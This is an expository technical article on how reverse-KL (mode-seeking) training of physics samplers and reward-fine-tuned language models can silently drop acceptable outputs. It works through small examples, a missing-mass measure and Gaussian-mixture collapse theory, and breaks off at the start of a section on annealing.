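# Mode-seeking training objectives and the silent loss of acceptable behaviors

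## Training a generator to match a score

A mode-seeking training objective tends to make a generative model produce only some of the outputs it should. The problem is familiar from variational inference, a family of statistical methods that approximate a probability distribution that is hard to work with by fitting an easier one to it. Researchers now use objectives of the same kind to train neural networks that simulate magnets and molecules. They also use them to train language models from rewards, though the formula is written differently.

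In all of these cases the trainer has a score, a function that assigns a number to any proposed output, but no collection of good outputs to imitate. The model has to learn from these numbers how often to produce each output. Gabrié (2026), in *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, distinguishes this task from ordinary generative modeling. A model of photographs learns from a large set of photographs whose distribution nobody can write down. In the sampling task, the formula for the distribution is known except for one unknown constant, but there are no data to learn from.

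### Energy, temperature and modes

Physicists express the score as an energy E(x), with low values for favorable outputs x. The exponential exp(−E(x)) turns each energy into a positive number that shrinks as the energy grows. Dividing by the sum of those numbers over every possible output gives probabilities:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−E(x)).

An energy-defined target is a distribution of this form that we can score at any point but cannot sample directly. Z is its normalizing constant. Adding a temperature T replaces exp(−E(x)) with exp(−E(x)/T). The distribution becomes flatter as T increases.

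Z cancels in the ratio of two outputs' probabilities, so a trainer can know that one output is twice as probable as another without knowing whether the two together hold 90% of the total probability or a billionth of it.

The Ising model, a much simplified magnet, gives a physical example. Each atom on a grid has a spin of +1 or −1, and each pair of neighbors with matching spins lowers the energy. *Variational Autoregressive Networks with probability priors* (Białas, Korcyl and colleagues, 2026) uses a 32-by-32 grid, for which Z is a sum over 2^1024 configurations. This model has an exact solution, unlike most systems of interest. Flipping every spin at once leaves the energy unchanged, so "mostly up" and "mostly down" are equally probable. Below a temperature of about 2.27, in the model's own units, a histogram of the magnetization shows two peaks, which separate completely with further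 cooling. Each peak is a mode, a region of high target probability separated from other such regions by low probability. A conventional simulation that flips one atom at a time has to pass through improbable mixed configurations to move between the modes, so it can stay trapped in one of them.

The same situation arises in language, though less neatly. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) uses the example of a request to name three cities in Europe, which many completely different sets of cities would satisfy. The paper distinguishes these alternatives from answers that only reword a reference answer. In terms of modes, rewordings belong to one region, while a different set of cities belongs to another. A score that gives every correct answer the same low energy, and every wrong answer a high one, therefore defines a target with very many acceptable regions.

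*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports that language models converge strongly on the same answers when asked for a single word, as in "Name a color". It draws on a census that put 96 such requests to 105 models, eight times each. This convergence alone does not show that a training objective is responsible, since the text the models learned from could also produce it.

The generator being trained is called the policy, written q for physics samplers and π for language models. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Solving Statistical Mechanics Using Variational Autoregressive Networks*, borrowed the term from reinforcement learning for a network that generates a magnet's spins one at a time, drawing each with a probability that depends on the spins before it. A language model writes a sentence token by token in the same way. This construction lets the trainer draw independent samples with little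 computation and calculate the exact probability q(x) of each one, and training relies on both.

### Two ways to measure a mismatch

The usual measure of how far a policy is from its target is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, and it takes different values depending on which distribution supplies the average:

- forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)], an average over samples from the target;
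- reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)], an average over samples from the policy.

Both divergences are zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. The literature calls forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that these labels describe policies that cannot match the target exactly. A sufficiently flexible policy that reached the global optimum of either divergence would approximate the whole target well.

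A magnet of two atoms is small enough to work through by hand. Its energy is −1 when the atoms point the same way and +1 when they point opposite ways, and the temperature is 0.5. Policy A gives almost no probability to one of the two states in which the atoms align. Policy B has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over all four states.

| Configuration | Energy | exp(−E/T) | Target p | Policy A | Policy B |
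|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both up | −1 | 7.39 | 0.491 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| up, down | +1 | 0.14 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| down, up | +1 | 0.14 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| both down | −1 | 7.39 | 0.491 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The third column sums to Z = 15.05. With natural logarithms, the reverse KL is 0.62 for Policy A and 1.33 for Policy B, while the forward KL is 1.58 for A and 0.60 for B, so the two measures rank the policies in opposite order.

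The "both down" row is the main reason Policy A's forward KL is high. It contributes 0.491 × log(0.491/0.01), or +1.91, because the target puts almost half its weight there. In the reverse sum, the same row has a weight of only 0.01 and contributes −0.04. Minimizing reverse KL over these two policies would select Policy A, which almost never produces half of the acceptable configurations.

### Training on the policy's own samples

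The reason for using reverse KL anyway is that a trainer can compute it. Substituting the formula for p into the definition gives

KL(q‖p) = average over q of [log q(x) + E(x)/T] + log Z.

The trainer can compute everything inside the brackets. It draws a batch from the policy, evaluates the energy and log-probability of each sample, and takes the mean. Log Z is unknown, but it is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. In the two-atom magnet, the bracketed average is −2.09 for Policy A and −1.39 for Policy B. The difference of 0.70 equals the difference between their reverse KL values.

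Training uses a gradient to determine how to adjust the policy's parameters. Wu and colleagues give it as the average, over the policy's own samples, of [E(x)/T + log q(x)] multiplied by the gradient of log q(x). A step against this gradient shifts probability from samples with a high bracketed value to samples with a low one. The constant log Z drops out because the policy's probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of log q(x) averages to zero and adding any constant to the bracket leaves the overall average unchanged. Wu and colleagues describe the network as training on "data produced by itself", and *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) calls the procedure self-sampling.

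Forward KL does not allow this. Minimizing it amounts to maximum-likelihood training, in which the policy learns to assign high probability to a given set of examples. Those examples have to come from the target, and producing them is the problem the policy was supposed to solve. Nicoli and colleagues point out that a physicist who already had representative configurations could measure most quantities on them directly and would not need a trained sampler. They identify the free energy, −T log Z, as an exception. Conventional methods obtain it by running many simulations along a path of parameter values. A sampler trained on examples from a single point on that path makes the other simulations unnecessary.

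*Boltzmann generators*, the molecular samplers that Noé and colleagues introduced in 2019, combine the two objectives and estimate the forward divergence from a small set of target samples, according to *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching* (2025). The forward term can only train the policy on regions that appear in that set, so someone must find those regions beforehand.

### The evidence lower bound and importance weights

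Statisticians reach the same objective from Bayesian inference, where the joint probability of the unknown quantities z and the data, p(z, data), is easy to evaluate. They want the posterior distribution, which is p(z, data) divided by p(data). The divisor, called the "evidence", corresponds to Z, and −log p(z, data) corresponds to the energy. The evidence quickly becomes infeasible to compute as the data grow. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of n data points that may each belong to any of K clusters, for which the evidence is a sum of K^n terms.

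Their way around it is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(q) = average over q of [log p(z, data) − log q(z)].

The ELBO (evidence lower bound) satisfies log p(data) = KL(q‖posterior) + ELBO(q). Since KL is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence, log p(data). The log evidence is fixed, so raising the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by the same amount. The ELBO equals the bracketed average from the previous section, up to sign. Policy A has an ELBO of 2.09 and Policy B has 1.39. The upper limit, log Z, is 2.71.

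The ELBO's ceiling is known in the two-atom case, but it usually isn't, so a trainer who sees the ELBO level off at 2.09 cannot tell whether it has reached the ceiling. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) object to the ELBO as a test of quality for this reason in *Yes, but Did It Work?*. Because the constant is unknown, the ELBO's scale can't be interpreted, and no value on it shows that the fit can be trusted.

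Importance weights offer a way to correct an imperfect policy after training. The weight of a sample is

w(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / q(x),

which is large where the policy produces an output too rarely and small where it produces it too often. Averages that count each sample in proportion to its weight approach the averages under the target as the number of samples grows. The plain mean of the weights is an estimate of Z.

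For Policy A, a "both up" sample has a weight of 7.6, a mixed one 13.5 and a "both down" one 739. Averaged at the rates Policy A draws them, these weights come to 15.05, which is Z. The correction works as long as the batch includes a "both down" sample. A batch of 50 draws has about a 60% chance of containing none, in which case the weights look fairly even but the estimate of Z is about 7.7, half the true value. More draws would fix the estimate here. But reweighting cannot recover outputs missing from the sample, and Nicoli and colleagues point out that a policy's probability in some region can be so close to zero that a sample of any reasonable size misses it.

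### Rewards, and the argument in four premises

Fine-tuning a language model on a reward also fits it to an energy-defined target. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) proves that maximizing the reward minus β times the reverse KL to the reference model (the model before fine-tuning) is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to a target distribution. This target is the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β) and normalized. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) derives the same equivalence by showing that the gradients of the two objectives are proportional, with opposite signs.

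The claim that such training silently loses acceptable behaviors therefore applies, if correct, to both models of magnets and language models. It depends on four premises, any of which can be false in a particular case.

1. The target holds several acceptable regions. For the magnet, symmetry guarantees it. For a fine-tuned language model it depends on the reward, the reference model and β, and GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common settings often produce a target with a single peak. A perfect fit to such a target would be narrow too, and the fault would lie with the target.

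2. The fit drops some of them. Ciarella, Trinquier and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems*, trained a simple network by reverse KL on a magnet with two equal peaks and found that, for large systems, solutions with only one peak dominated the training. Researchers disagree about the cause. Gabrié regards the tendency as intrinsic to the objective, so that a more expressive network does not cure it, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues put more weight on the shape of the target.

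3. The usual measures do not show the loss. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, constructs a sampler that misses 87% of the target's probability and yet has an effective sample size, a measure of how even the importance weights are, of 0.99 out of a possible 1.

4. The loss matters. This depends on the use. A sampler that has learned only the "up" half of a magnet still gives the correct average energy, since both halves have the same energies, but it gives a strongly positive average magnetization where the true value is zero. For language models, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) contrasts requests such as "Name one meaning of life", where variety is important, with questions such as how many atoms 6.71 grams of sulfur contain. A model that has lost all but one way of giving the number of sulfur atoms has lost little.

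## What counts as losing an acceptable behavior

To define a loss, we have to compare what a policy produces with what it should produce, one region of outputs at a time. Let p_j be the target's probability in region j and q_j the policy's. Xu adds up the shortfalls and calls the total the missing mass:

M = Σ max(p_j − q_j, 0), summed over all regions j.

A region where the policy puts more probability than the target does adds nothing to M. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the total excess equals the total shortfall, and M equals the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 when the policy matches the target perfectly and 1 when no region has probability under both.

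M also limits the error in the policy's averages. If a quantity is constant within each region, the policy's average is off by at most M times the difference between the quantity's highest and lowest values. The previous section's sampler, which has learned only the "up" half of a magnet, reaches this limit. If the magnetization is always +1 or −1, the sampler's M is 0.5 and its average magnetization is off by exactly 1.

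Xu prefers this graded measure, M, to a count of the modes a sampler visits. If a sampler gives 1% of its probability to a mode that holds 40% of the target, the mode counts as visited, but M rises by 0.39.

### Regions the policy never reaches

Xu splits M into two parts. Support loss is the total target probability of the regions the policy never reaches (q_j = 0). Weight misallocation is the total shortfall in regions the policy reaches too rarely.

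The same kind of sampler can miss modes entirely or reach them all with the wrong probabilities. Xu trained two versions of one design on a target with 32 modes, changing only a setting that limits the size of the gradients. The first version reached a single mode. That mode holds about 43% of the target's probability, so losing the other 31 gave a missing mass of only 0.569, all of it support loss. The second version reached all 32 modes but had a missing mass of 0.559, all of it misallocation. A user who drew enough samples from the second version would eventually see every mode.

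If this definition's zero is taken literally, most models cannot lose support. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that the softmax at the end of a language model gives every token some positive probability, so every finite text has positive probability too. The same is true, in theory, of the physics networks that Nicoli and colleagues study. Xu's own calculations treat a region as unvisited when no sample lands in it, so whether a region counts as unvisited depends on the number of samples. If a region holds 0.001% of the policy's probability, a run of 40,000 samples will miss it about two times in three.

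Nicoli and colleagues replace the zero with a threshold that depends on the target. They define the effective support as the outputs for which

q(x) > ε p(x),

where ε is a small number that the user picks. The policy has dropped every other output that the target contains. If the dropped outputs together hold a share P of the target, the policy gives them at most εP, so the chance that N samples all miss them is at least (1 − εP)^N. With half the target dropped at an ε of one in a million, 10,000 samples will contain no trace of that half at least 99.5% of the time.

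An absolute threshold, which counts an output as lost whenever q(x) < ε, fails even for a perfect policy. Suppose the target spreads its probability evenly over a million answers and the policy copies it exactly. Each answer has a probability of one in a million, so a threshold of one in 100,000 would count all of them as lost. Real targets often give each output a tiny probability. At very high temperatures, each configuration of a 32-by-32 magnet has a probability close to 1/2^1024, and any particular page of text is also extremely improbable. An absolute threshold can also miss a real loss. If a mode holds 40% of the target's probability but only 0.1% of the policy's, the same threshold would not count it as lost, whereas a relative threshold of one in a hundred would.

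The relative threshold applies to single outputs, but it can also be applied to the regions used to define M. Support loss is then the missing mass in regions where q_j is at most ε p_j, with ε so small that a realistic number of samples would include nothing from the region. Changing ε moves missing mass between support loss and misallocation but leaves M unchanged.

### A worked example with five outputs

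In a small example from Dymetman, a reference model gives five possible outputs probabilities of (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), and an automatic check accepts the first three. The target here is the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on passing the check. Filtering sets the last two probabilities to zero and doubles the others, giving (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), so the valid outputs keep their relative odds.

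A "single-answer" policy that always produces the first output falls short by 0.44 on the second and 0.36 on the third, so its missing mass is 0.80, all of it support loss. A "lopsided" policy with probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01) falls short by 0.15 on the first output and 0.39 on the second. Its missing mass is 0.54, all of it misallocation, because each valid output still appears at least once in 20 draws on average.

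| Policy | Passes the check | Support loss | Misallocation | M | M among valid outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lopsided | 98% | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Filtered model plus 7% invalid outputs | 93% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Reference model | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

For the last column, we divide each policy's probabilities by its pass rate before comparing them with the target. This is necessary because the reference model's M of 0.50 is close to the lopsided policy's 0.54, even though the reference model has lost no valid behavior. It puts half of its probability on invalid outputs, which lowers the probability of every valid output in the same proportion.

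The two-atom magnet from the previous section has the same problem. M is 0.48 for both Policy A, which almost never produces "both down", and Policy B, which spreads its probability evenly over all four states. If we compare only the two aligned states, M is 0.49 for Policy A and 0 for Policy B.

### Changes that resemble a loss

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It can fall without any loss of acceptable behavior, though researchers often use a fall as a sign of loss. In Dymetman's example, going from the reference model to the filtered model lowers the entropy from 1.57 to 1.05 (with natural logarithms), but no valid output becomes less likely relative to the other valid outputs. A loss can also leave the entropy unchanged. Swapping the filtered model's first two probabilities gives (0.44, 0.20, 0.36, 0, 0), which has the same entropy but a missing mass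 of 0.24.

For language models, entropy is usually averaged over tokens, which is even further from a count of behaviors. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues found that some models' entropy per token rose during reinforcement learning while the entropy of their final answers fell. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) relates entropy per token to semantic diversity, or how much sampled texts differ in meaning. In fine-tuned models, a given increase in entropy went with nearly three times as large an increase in semantic diversity as in models without fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model could therefore have lower entropy and still express as wide a range of meanings.

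Diversity also falls when a model stops making mistakes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) separates this effect from narrowing among the correct outputs. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, 83.4% of the fall in diversity remained after the analysis discarded incorrect outputs. The figure was 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, both collections of short programming problems. The same drop in a general diversity score could therefore come mostly from losing correct outputs on one task and from making fewer mistakes on another.

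Even after incorrect outputs are excluded, one can measure either how much the valid outputs repeat each other or how much valid variety a fixed number of attempts produces. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, had models write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks and counted two programs as equivalent if they gave the same results on test inputs. Preference-tuned models repeated themselves more among their valid programs than models trained only on example answers, but they wrote so many more valid programs that their 32 attempts had more valid variety overall. By the last column of the table above, preference tuning caused a loss, but a user who wanted as many different working programs as possible from 32 attempts would still choose the preference-tuned model.

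A behavior can also be rare without being lost. If a policy produces it once in a thousand samples, a test with 100 samples has about a 10% chance of finding it, while one with 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. In one set of hard graph-coloring puzzles from *The Invisible Leash*, a base model solved 12% on a single attempt, and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 96%. Given 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models solved all of them, so the base model could produce correct solutions even though a single attempt usually failed.

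### How the choice of regions changes the verdict

If the first two outputs in Dymetman's example are two wordings of the same answer, they belong to one region with a target probability of 0.64. The single-answer policy's missing mass then drops from 0.80 to 0.36, while the lopsided policy's stays at 0.54. This reverses their ranking, although neither policy has changed.

Putting all three valid outputs into one region reduces M to 0 for the single-answer policy and 0.02 for the lopsided one. Merging regions can never raise M, because it can only let an excess in one region cancel a shortfall in another. The common measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so it effectively puts all correct answers into one region. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) describes it as a statement about the total probability of correct answers, regardless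 of how that probability is spread among them.

Very small regions are no better. If every configuration of the 32-by-32 magnet were its own region, 10,000 samples from a perfect sampler would leave almost all of them empty.

People have to decide where one behavior ends and another begins in text, whereas modes in physics have natural boundaries. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a test of output diversity, counts two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one response.

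Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that the boundary between regions should depend on the task, and they distinguish eight types of task. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has several correct answers, and each is a separate region. "How many divisors does 196 have?" has only one correct answer, so the differences that matter are between methods of solving it. For a riddle or a story, the differences that matter are in creative elements such as plot and setting.

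They tested this idea on 105 pairs of responses, which 11 people labeled as the same or meaningfully different. When language models judged the pairs by the rule for each task type, their judgments had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority label. NoveltyBench's general-purpose classifier had a correlation of 0.60 overall, and only 0.13 on questions with several correct answers. There were 15 pairs of each type, so 0.13 is a rough estimate. Still, researchers using a classifier that draws the boundaries in the wrong places could report a loss where users would find none, or miss one that users would notice.

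M also requires each output to belong to exactly one region, but a long response can belong to several. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics to the language model Llama 2 and sampled five responses to each question. The base model mostly argued for "yes" or for "no", while the chat version presented both sides much more often. If "yes", "no" and "both" are separate regions and the base model is the target, the chat version has a large missing mass, even though someone who reads one of its two-sided responses gets both views. Lake and colleagues attribute most of the apparent drop in diversity to this kind of merging and to the removal of unhelpful content.

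### Acceptable to people, or probable under the target

People judge an answer as either acceptable or not, but an energy-defined target assigns probabilities by score, and small differences in score can become very large differences in probability. An acceptable answer may therefore have almost no probability under the target. If its probability is 0.0001, never giving that answer adds only 0.0001 to the policy's missing mass.

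*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) draws a similar distinction for questions on which people disagree. A model has "distributional pluralism" if it gives each answer as often as some target population does. It has "Overton pluralism" if its responses include every reasonable answer, however common each one is. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of viewpoints that a society accepts at a given time (*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, 2026). M requires a distributional standard because it uses a probability for every region, and the Overton standard only lists the permitted answers.

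A researcher can measure how many acceptable behaviors a model still produces by counting its distinct valid responses. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) uses 22 tasks that each have many valid answers and a program to check them. It takes 100 responses per task from a model and counts the distinct valid ones. Instruction-tuned models gave valid responses more than 70% of the time, but produced fewer than 30 distinct valid answers when the prompt included examples. The count doesn't require target probabilities, but it depends heavily on the number of samples. If a task has thousands of valid answers, one may be missing from 100 responses only because the model gives it rarely.

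The two standards agree for the magnet because a physicist wants each configuration to appear at exactly the rate the target gives it. They can disagree in either direction for a fine-tuned language model, as two changes to Dymetman's example show.

First, suppose the check mistakenly rejects the fourth output, which people would also accept. A policy identical to the filtered model matches its target perfectly, so its missing mass M is 0. But the reference model restricted to the four outputs people would accept has probabilities (0.13, 0.29, 0.24, 0.33, 0). Measured against that distribution, the same policy has a missing mass of 0.33, all of it support loss.

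Suppose instead that the check is correct and the trainer sets β, the weight of the KL penalty, to about 0.45. By Dymetman's formula, the target then gives 90% of its probability to valid outputs and 5% to each of the two invalid ones. The filtered model never produces the two invalid outputs, so its missing mass against this target is 0.10, again all support loss, even though it has lost only wrong answers.

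## How reverse KL comes to drop a mode

A policy can leave out much of its target and still have a low reverse KL. Suppose it produces only outputs in some region S, and copies the target's relative odds within S. If p(S) is the target's total probability in S, the policy's probabilities are q(x) = p(x)/p(S) inside the region and zero outside. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is then 1/p(S) for every output the policy produces, and averaging its logarithm gives

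KL(q‖p) = −log p(S).

The reverse KL of any policy that stays inside S is −log p(S) plus the policy's divergence from the target restricted to S. That divergence is never negative, so the reverse KL is lowest, at −log p(S), when the policy matches the target's odds within S. The forward KL of any such policy is infinite, because the target gives positive probability to outputs that the policy never produces.

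If a policy copies the target within S and omits the rest, the missing mass is M = 1 − p(S) and the reverse KL is −log(1 − M). This is 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when the policy drops 1% of the target's probability, 0.69 when it drops half, and 6.9 when it drops 99.9%. The reverse KL depends only on how much probability the missing region holds, not on how many modes the region contains or how much its outputs differ from the remaining ones.

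### Policies that cannot match the target

Yao and colleagues give a small example with two isolated peaks:

p = 0.8 N(0, 0.2) + 0.2 N(3, 0.2).

The larger bell curve is centered at 0 and the smaller one at 3. The reverse KL is −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats, if the model keeps only the large peak, and −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats, if it keeps only the small one. A single Gaussian trained by reverse KL will converge to one of the two peaks, and Yao and colleagues note that no divergence estimated from the Gaussian's own samples can detect the other.

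A single wide Gaussian could also cover both peaks. The table compares the options, with each peak's variance set to 0.2. The wide Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the whole mixture.

| Gaussian policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, on the large peak | 0.22 | 4.0 |
| Narrow, on the small peak | 1.61 | 17.5 |
| Wide, across both peaks | 1.23 | 0.55 |

About a quarter of the wide Gaussian's samples fall between 1 and 2, where the target has only about 1% of its probability. Those samples give the wide fit a high reverse KL. Few of the target's samples fall in that range, so the wide fit has the lower forward KL. The forward values are finite because a Gaussian's tails never reach zero.

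The fit in the middle row is worse than the wide Gaussian even by reverse KL, but training can end there. Once the mean is at the small peak, any slight shift moves samples to regions where the target is less probable, so the gradient pushes the mean back.

When a policy is restricted, reverse KL favors dropping a mode even more strongly in larger systems. Dropping one of the two peaks in a cold magnet's distribution adds 0.69 nats to the reverse KL whatever the size of the grid, while small errors in how neighboring spins relate to each other add up over the whole grid. If a network could cover both peaks on a 32-by-32 grid only by modeling the spins slightly less accurately, dropping a peak would give the lower reverse KL once the extra error exceeded 0.0007 nats per spin.

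### Policies that can match the target

Many papers treat the loss of modes as a property of reverse KL itself. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, says that language models trained by reinforcement learning lose variety in their solutions because reverse KL's "mode-seeking behavior" reinforces the first high-reward solution found.

The single Gaussian behaves this way because no setting of its mean and variance reproduces two peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues show how much depends on that restriction by fitting two kinds of policy with each divergence. With a Gaussian, reverse and forward KL gave the familiar mode-seeking and mass-covering results. With a categorical policy, which has a separate adjustable probability for each possible output, both divergences led to a good approximation of the whole target. (Whether language models are flexible enough to match their targets is a separate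 question, which comes up later with pass/fail rewards.)

In the example with two peaks, a flexible policy that has dropped the small peak can lower its reverse KL by moving some probability back to it. Suppose the policy models each peak perfectly, and only the split of probability between them can change. With everything on the large peak, its reverse KL is 0.223. Moving 1% of the probability to the small peak lowers this to 0.181, and moving 5% lowers it to 0.094. The reduction per unit of probability moved is largest at the start, so dropping the small peak entirely cannot be optimal. More generally, reverse KL is a convex function of the policy's probabilities, and its only minimum is where the policy matches the target.

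Training, however, adjusts parameters and not the probabilities themselves. Let v be the policy's probability on the small peak, and suppose a softmax parameter controls it, as in most neural networks. The slope of the reverse KL with respect to that parameter is

v(1 − v) × [log(v/0.2) − log((1 − v)/0.8)].

Because the slope is multiplied by v, it shrinks toward zero as the peak disappears from the policy. Its size is 0.03 at v = 0.01 and about 0.00001 at v = 0.000001. Estimating the slope from samples is harder still, since at the smaller value only about one in 8,000 batches of 128 would contain anything from the small peak. GX-Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by starting their toy policies from a uniform distribution over 100 outputs, so that every region supplies samples from the beginning. A policy that starts out concentrated in one place lacks this advantage, even if it could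 represent the whole target.

### Two Gaussians trained to match two Gaussians

Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, worked out when training gets stuck for a policy that can match its target exactly. The target is a mixture of two round Gaussians with unit variance in d dimensions. One has mean μ* and weight w*, and the other has mean −μ* and weight 1 − w*. Each mean is a distance R from the origin, so the two are 2R apart. The policy is also a mixture of two such Gaussians, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and weights w₁ and w₂.

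They began with a case that favors success, setting the policy's weights to the correct values and keeping both means at the correct distance R from the origin. Training only has to turn the means in the right directions. Three numbers describe its progress:

- m₁ = μ₁·μ*/R², the alignment of the first mean with the target's axis;
- m₂ = μ₂·μ*/R², the alignment of the second mean with that axis;
- s = μ₁·μ₂/R², the alignment of the two means with each other.

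Each is the cosine of an angle and lies between −1 and 1. In a perfect fit m₁ = 1, m₂ = −1 and s = −1, so the means sit on opposite peaks. Soletskyi and colleagues count a run as collapsed if it ends with s above zero.

The reverse KL depends on the means only through these three numbers. Gradient flow, the idealized version of gradient descent with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, therefore reduces to three equations in any number of dimensions. The equation for m₁ is

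dm₁/dt = −(m₂ − m₁s) f(s) − w₁(1 − m₁²) g(m₁),

and the one for m₂ has the same form. The term with f comes from the policy's entropy and pushes the two means apart. The term with g comes from the target and pulls each mean toward one of the peaks. While the means are apart, f shrinks exponentially as R² grows, because two distant Gaussians barely overlap. When R is large, each mean therefore moves almost as if the other did not exist, toward the peak on its own side. If both start on the same side, they end up at the same peak. Soletskyi and colleagues call this mean alignment.

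Training can end at a fixed point, a combination of m₁, m₂ and s at which all movement stops. A fixed point is stable if the flow returns to it after a small disturbance.

- The correct fit is always stable.
- In a swapped fit, the heavier component sits on the lighter peak. This is stable once R is large enough. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the swapped policy reaches both modes but has a missing mass of 1/3, all of it misallocation.
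- If the two means coincide exactly (s = 1), the slightest disturbance drives them apart, so this fixed point is never stable.
- Above a critical separation R_c, another fixed point appears with s between 0 and 1. Both means lie near the same peak without coinciding, and numerical calculations show that this collapsed state is stable.

When both means collapse onto one peak, the reverse KL barely depends on the distance to the other peak. If the peak they land on has weight 2/3, the reverse KL is about −log(2/3), or 0.41, whether the other peak is 5 or 50 units away. At R_c, however, the gradient stops leading out of the collapsed state, although a better solution exists and the policy could represent it.

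Even above R_c, some starting points lead to the correct fit. In many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so m₁ and m₂ start within about 1/√d of zero. The line dividing the two peaks' zones of attraction lies within about 1/R² of zero, shifted toward the lighter peak. Comparing these distances, Soletskyi and colleagues conclude that a random start has a fair chance of putting the means on opposite sides of the line as long as d is no larger than about R⁴. In that range, they recommend restarting with another random seed. With R = 3, R⁴ is 81, and in much higher dimensions both means will almost always start on the heavier peak's side.

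### When a component loses its weight

If training also adjusts the component weights, a second mechanism appears, which Soletskyi and colleagues call vanishing weight. Early on, both means drift toward the same peak. Once one reaches it, the other component's weight starts to fall, because its samples land where the target is improbable. The gradient on a mean is proportional to its component's weight, so the lagging mean also slows down. It is still in a region of low probability, which it would have to cross to reach the uncovered peak.

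Whether the policy recovers depends on R. Soletskyi and colleagues trained mixtures in 10 dimensions on a target with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. At R = 1, the small weight recovered and training soon found the correct fit. At R = 1.9, the policy stayed almost collapsed for a long time before recovering, and at R = 2.5 it did not recover. Their approximation for large R predicts that the nearly collapsed period lasts around e^(R²), which makes it about 150 times longer at R = 3 than at R = 2. Someone who stopped training during this period would find a collapsed policy and could not tell from the flat loss that it would eventually have recovered. The approximation assumes infinitely small steps, and they found that fluctuations from realistic step sizes can also matter.

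The way the algorithm keeps the weights summing to one also affects whether a mode is dropped. In most of their work, Soletskyi and colleagues wrote each weight as w₁ = v₁/(v₁ + v₂) and trained the v's. They also tried taking ordinary gradient steps on the weights and then rescaling them. With the second method, one weight tended to go quickly to zero, even when the peaks were close together. Both methods minimize the same reverse KL over the same set of policies, so the objective cannot explain the difference.

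### The same pattern in neural networks

Soletskyi and colleagues then replaced the mixture with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns Gaussian noise into samples. Because the transformation is invertible, the trainer can calculate q(x) exactly. The two-dimensional target had two peaks, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. At R = 2.5, the trained flow covered both peaks. At R = 3.1, two clouds of samples began to form, but only one remained. Gaussian mixtures also lost a peak at R = 3.1. One component's weight vanished when training adjusted both means and weights, and both components moved to the same peak when it adjusted only the means.

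These are single illustrative runs, so a systematic search for the threshold repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds. The flows had a finite threshold, which fell as the number of dimensions rose. The threshold for Gaussian mixtures was slightly higher but followed the same trend. When the starting noise was drawn from two separate clouds, however, some seeds avoided collapse at every separation tried, in up to 128 dimensions.

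The flows are weaker evidence than the mixtures that training causes the collapse. The six-layer flows in these experiments can only approximate two separate clouds, and the approximation may become harder as the clouds move apart. A mixture of two Gaussians can equal the target at any distance, but it still collapsed. The results also help reconcile Gabrié, who holds that more expressive networks do not cure mode collapse, with GX-Chen and colleagues. They can both be right because Gabrié's claim is about where training ends up, whereas the categorical fits show the best possible solution.

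### Starting hot and cooling slowly

If training gets stuck because the peaks are too far apart, one remedy is to start with a target in which they merge. Annealing does this by starting training at a high temperature T and gradually lowering it to 1. In *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026) extended the two-Gaussian theory to predict which cooling schedules work. Their policy can also adjust the width of its two components so that it can follow the target as it cools and narrows.

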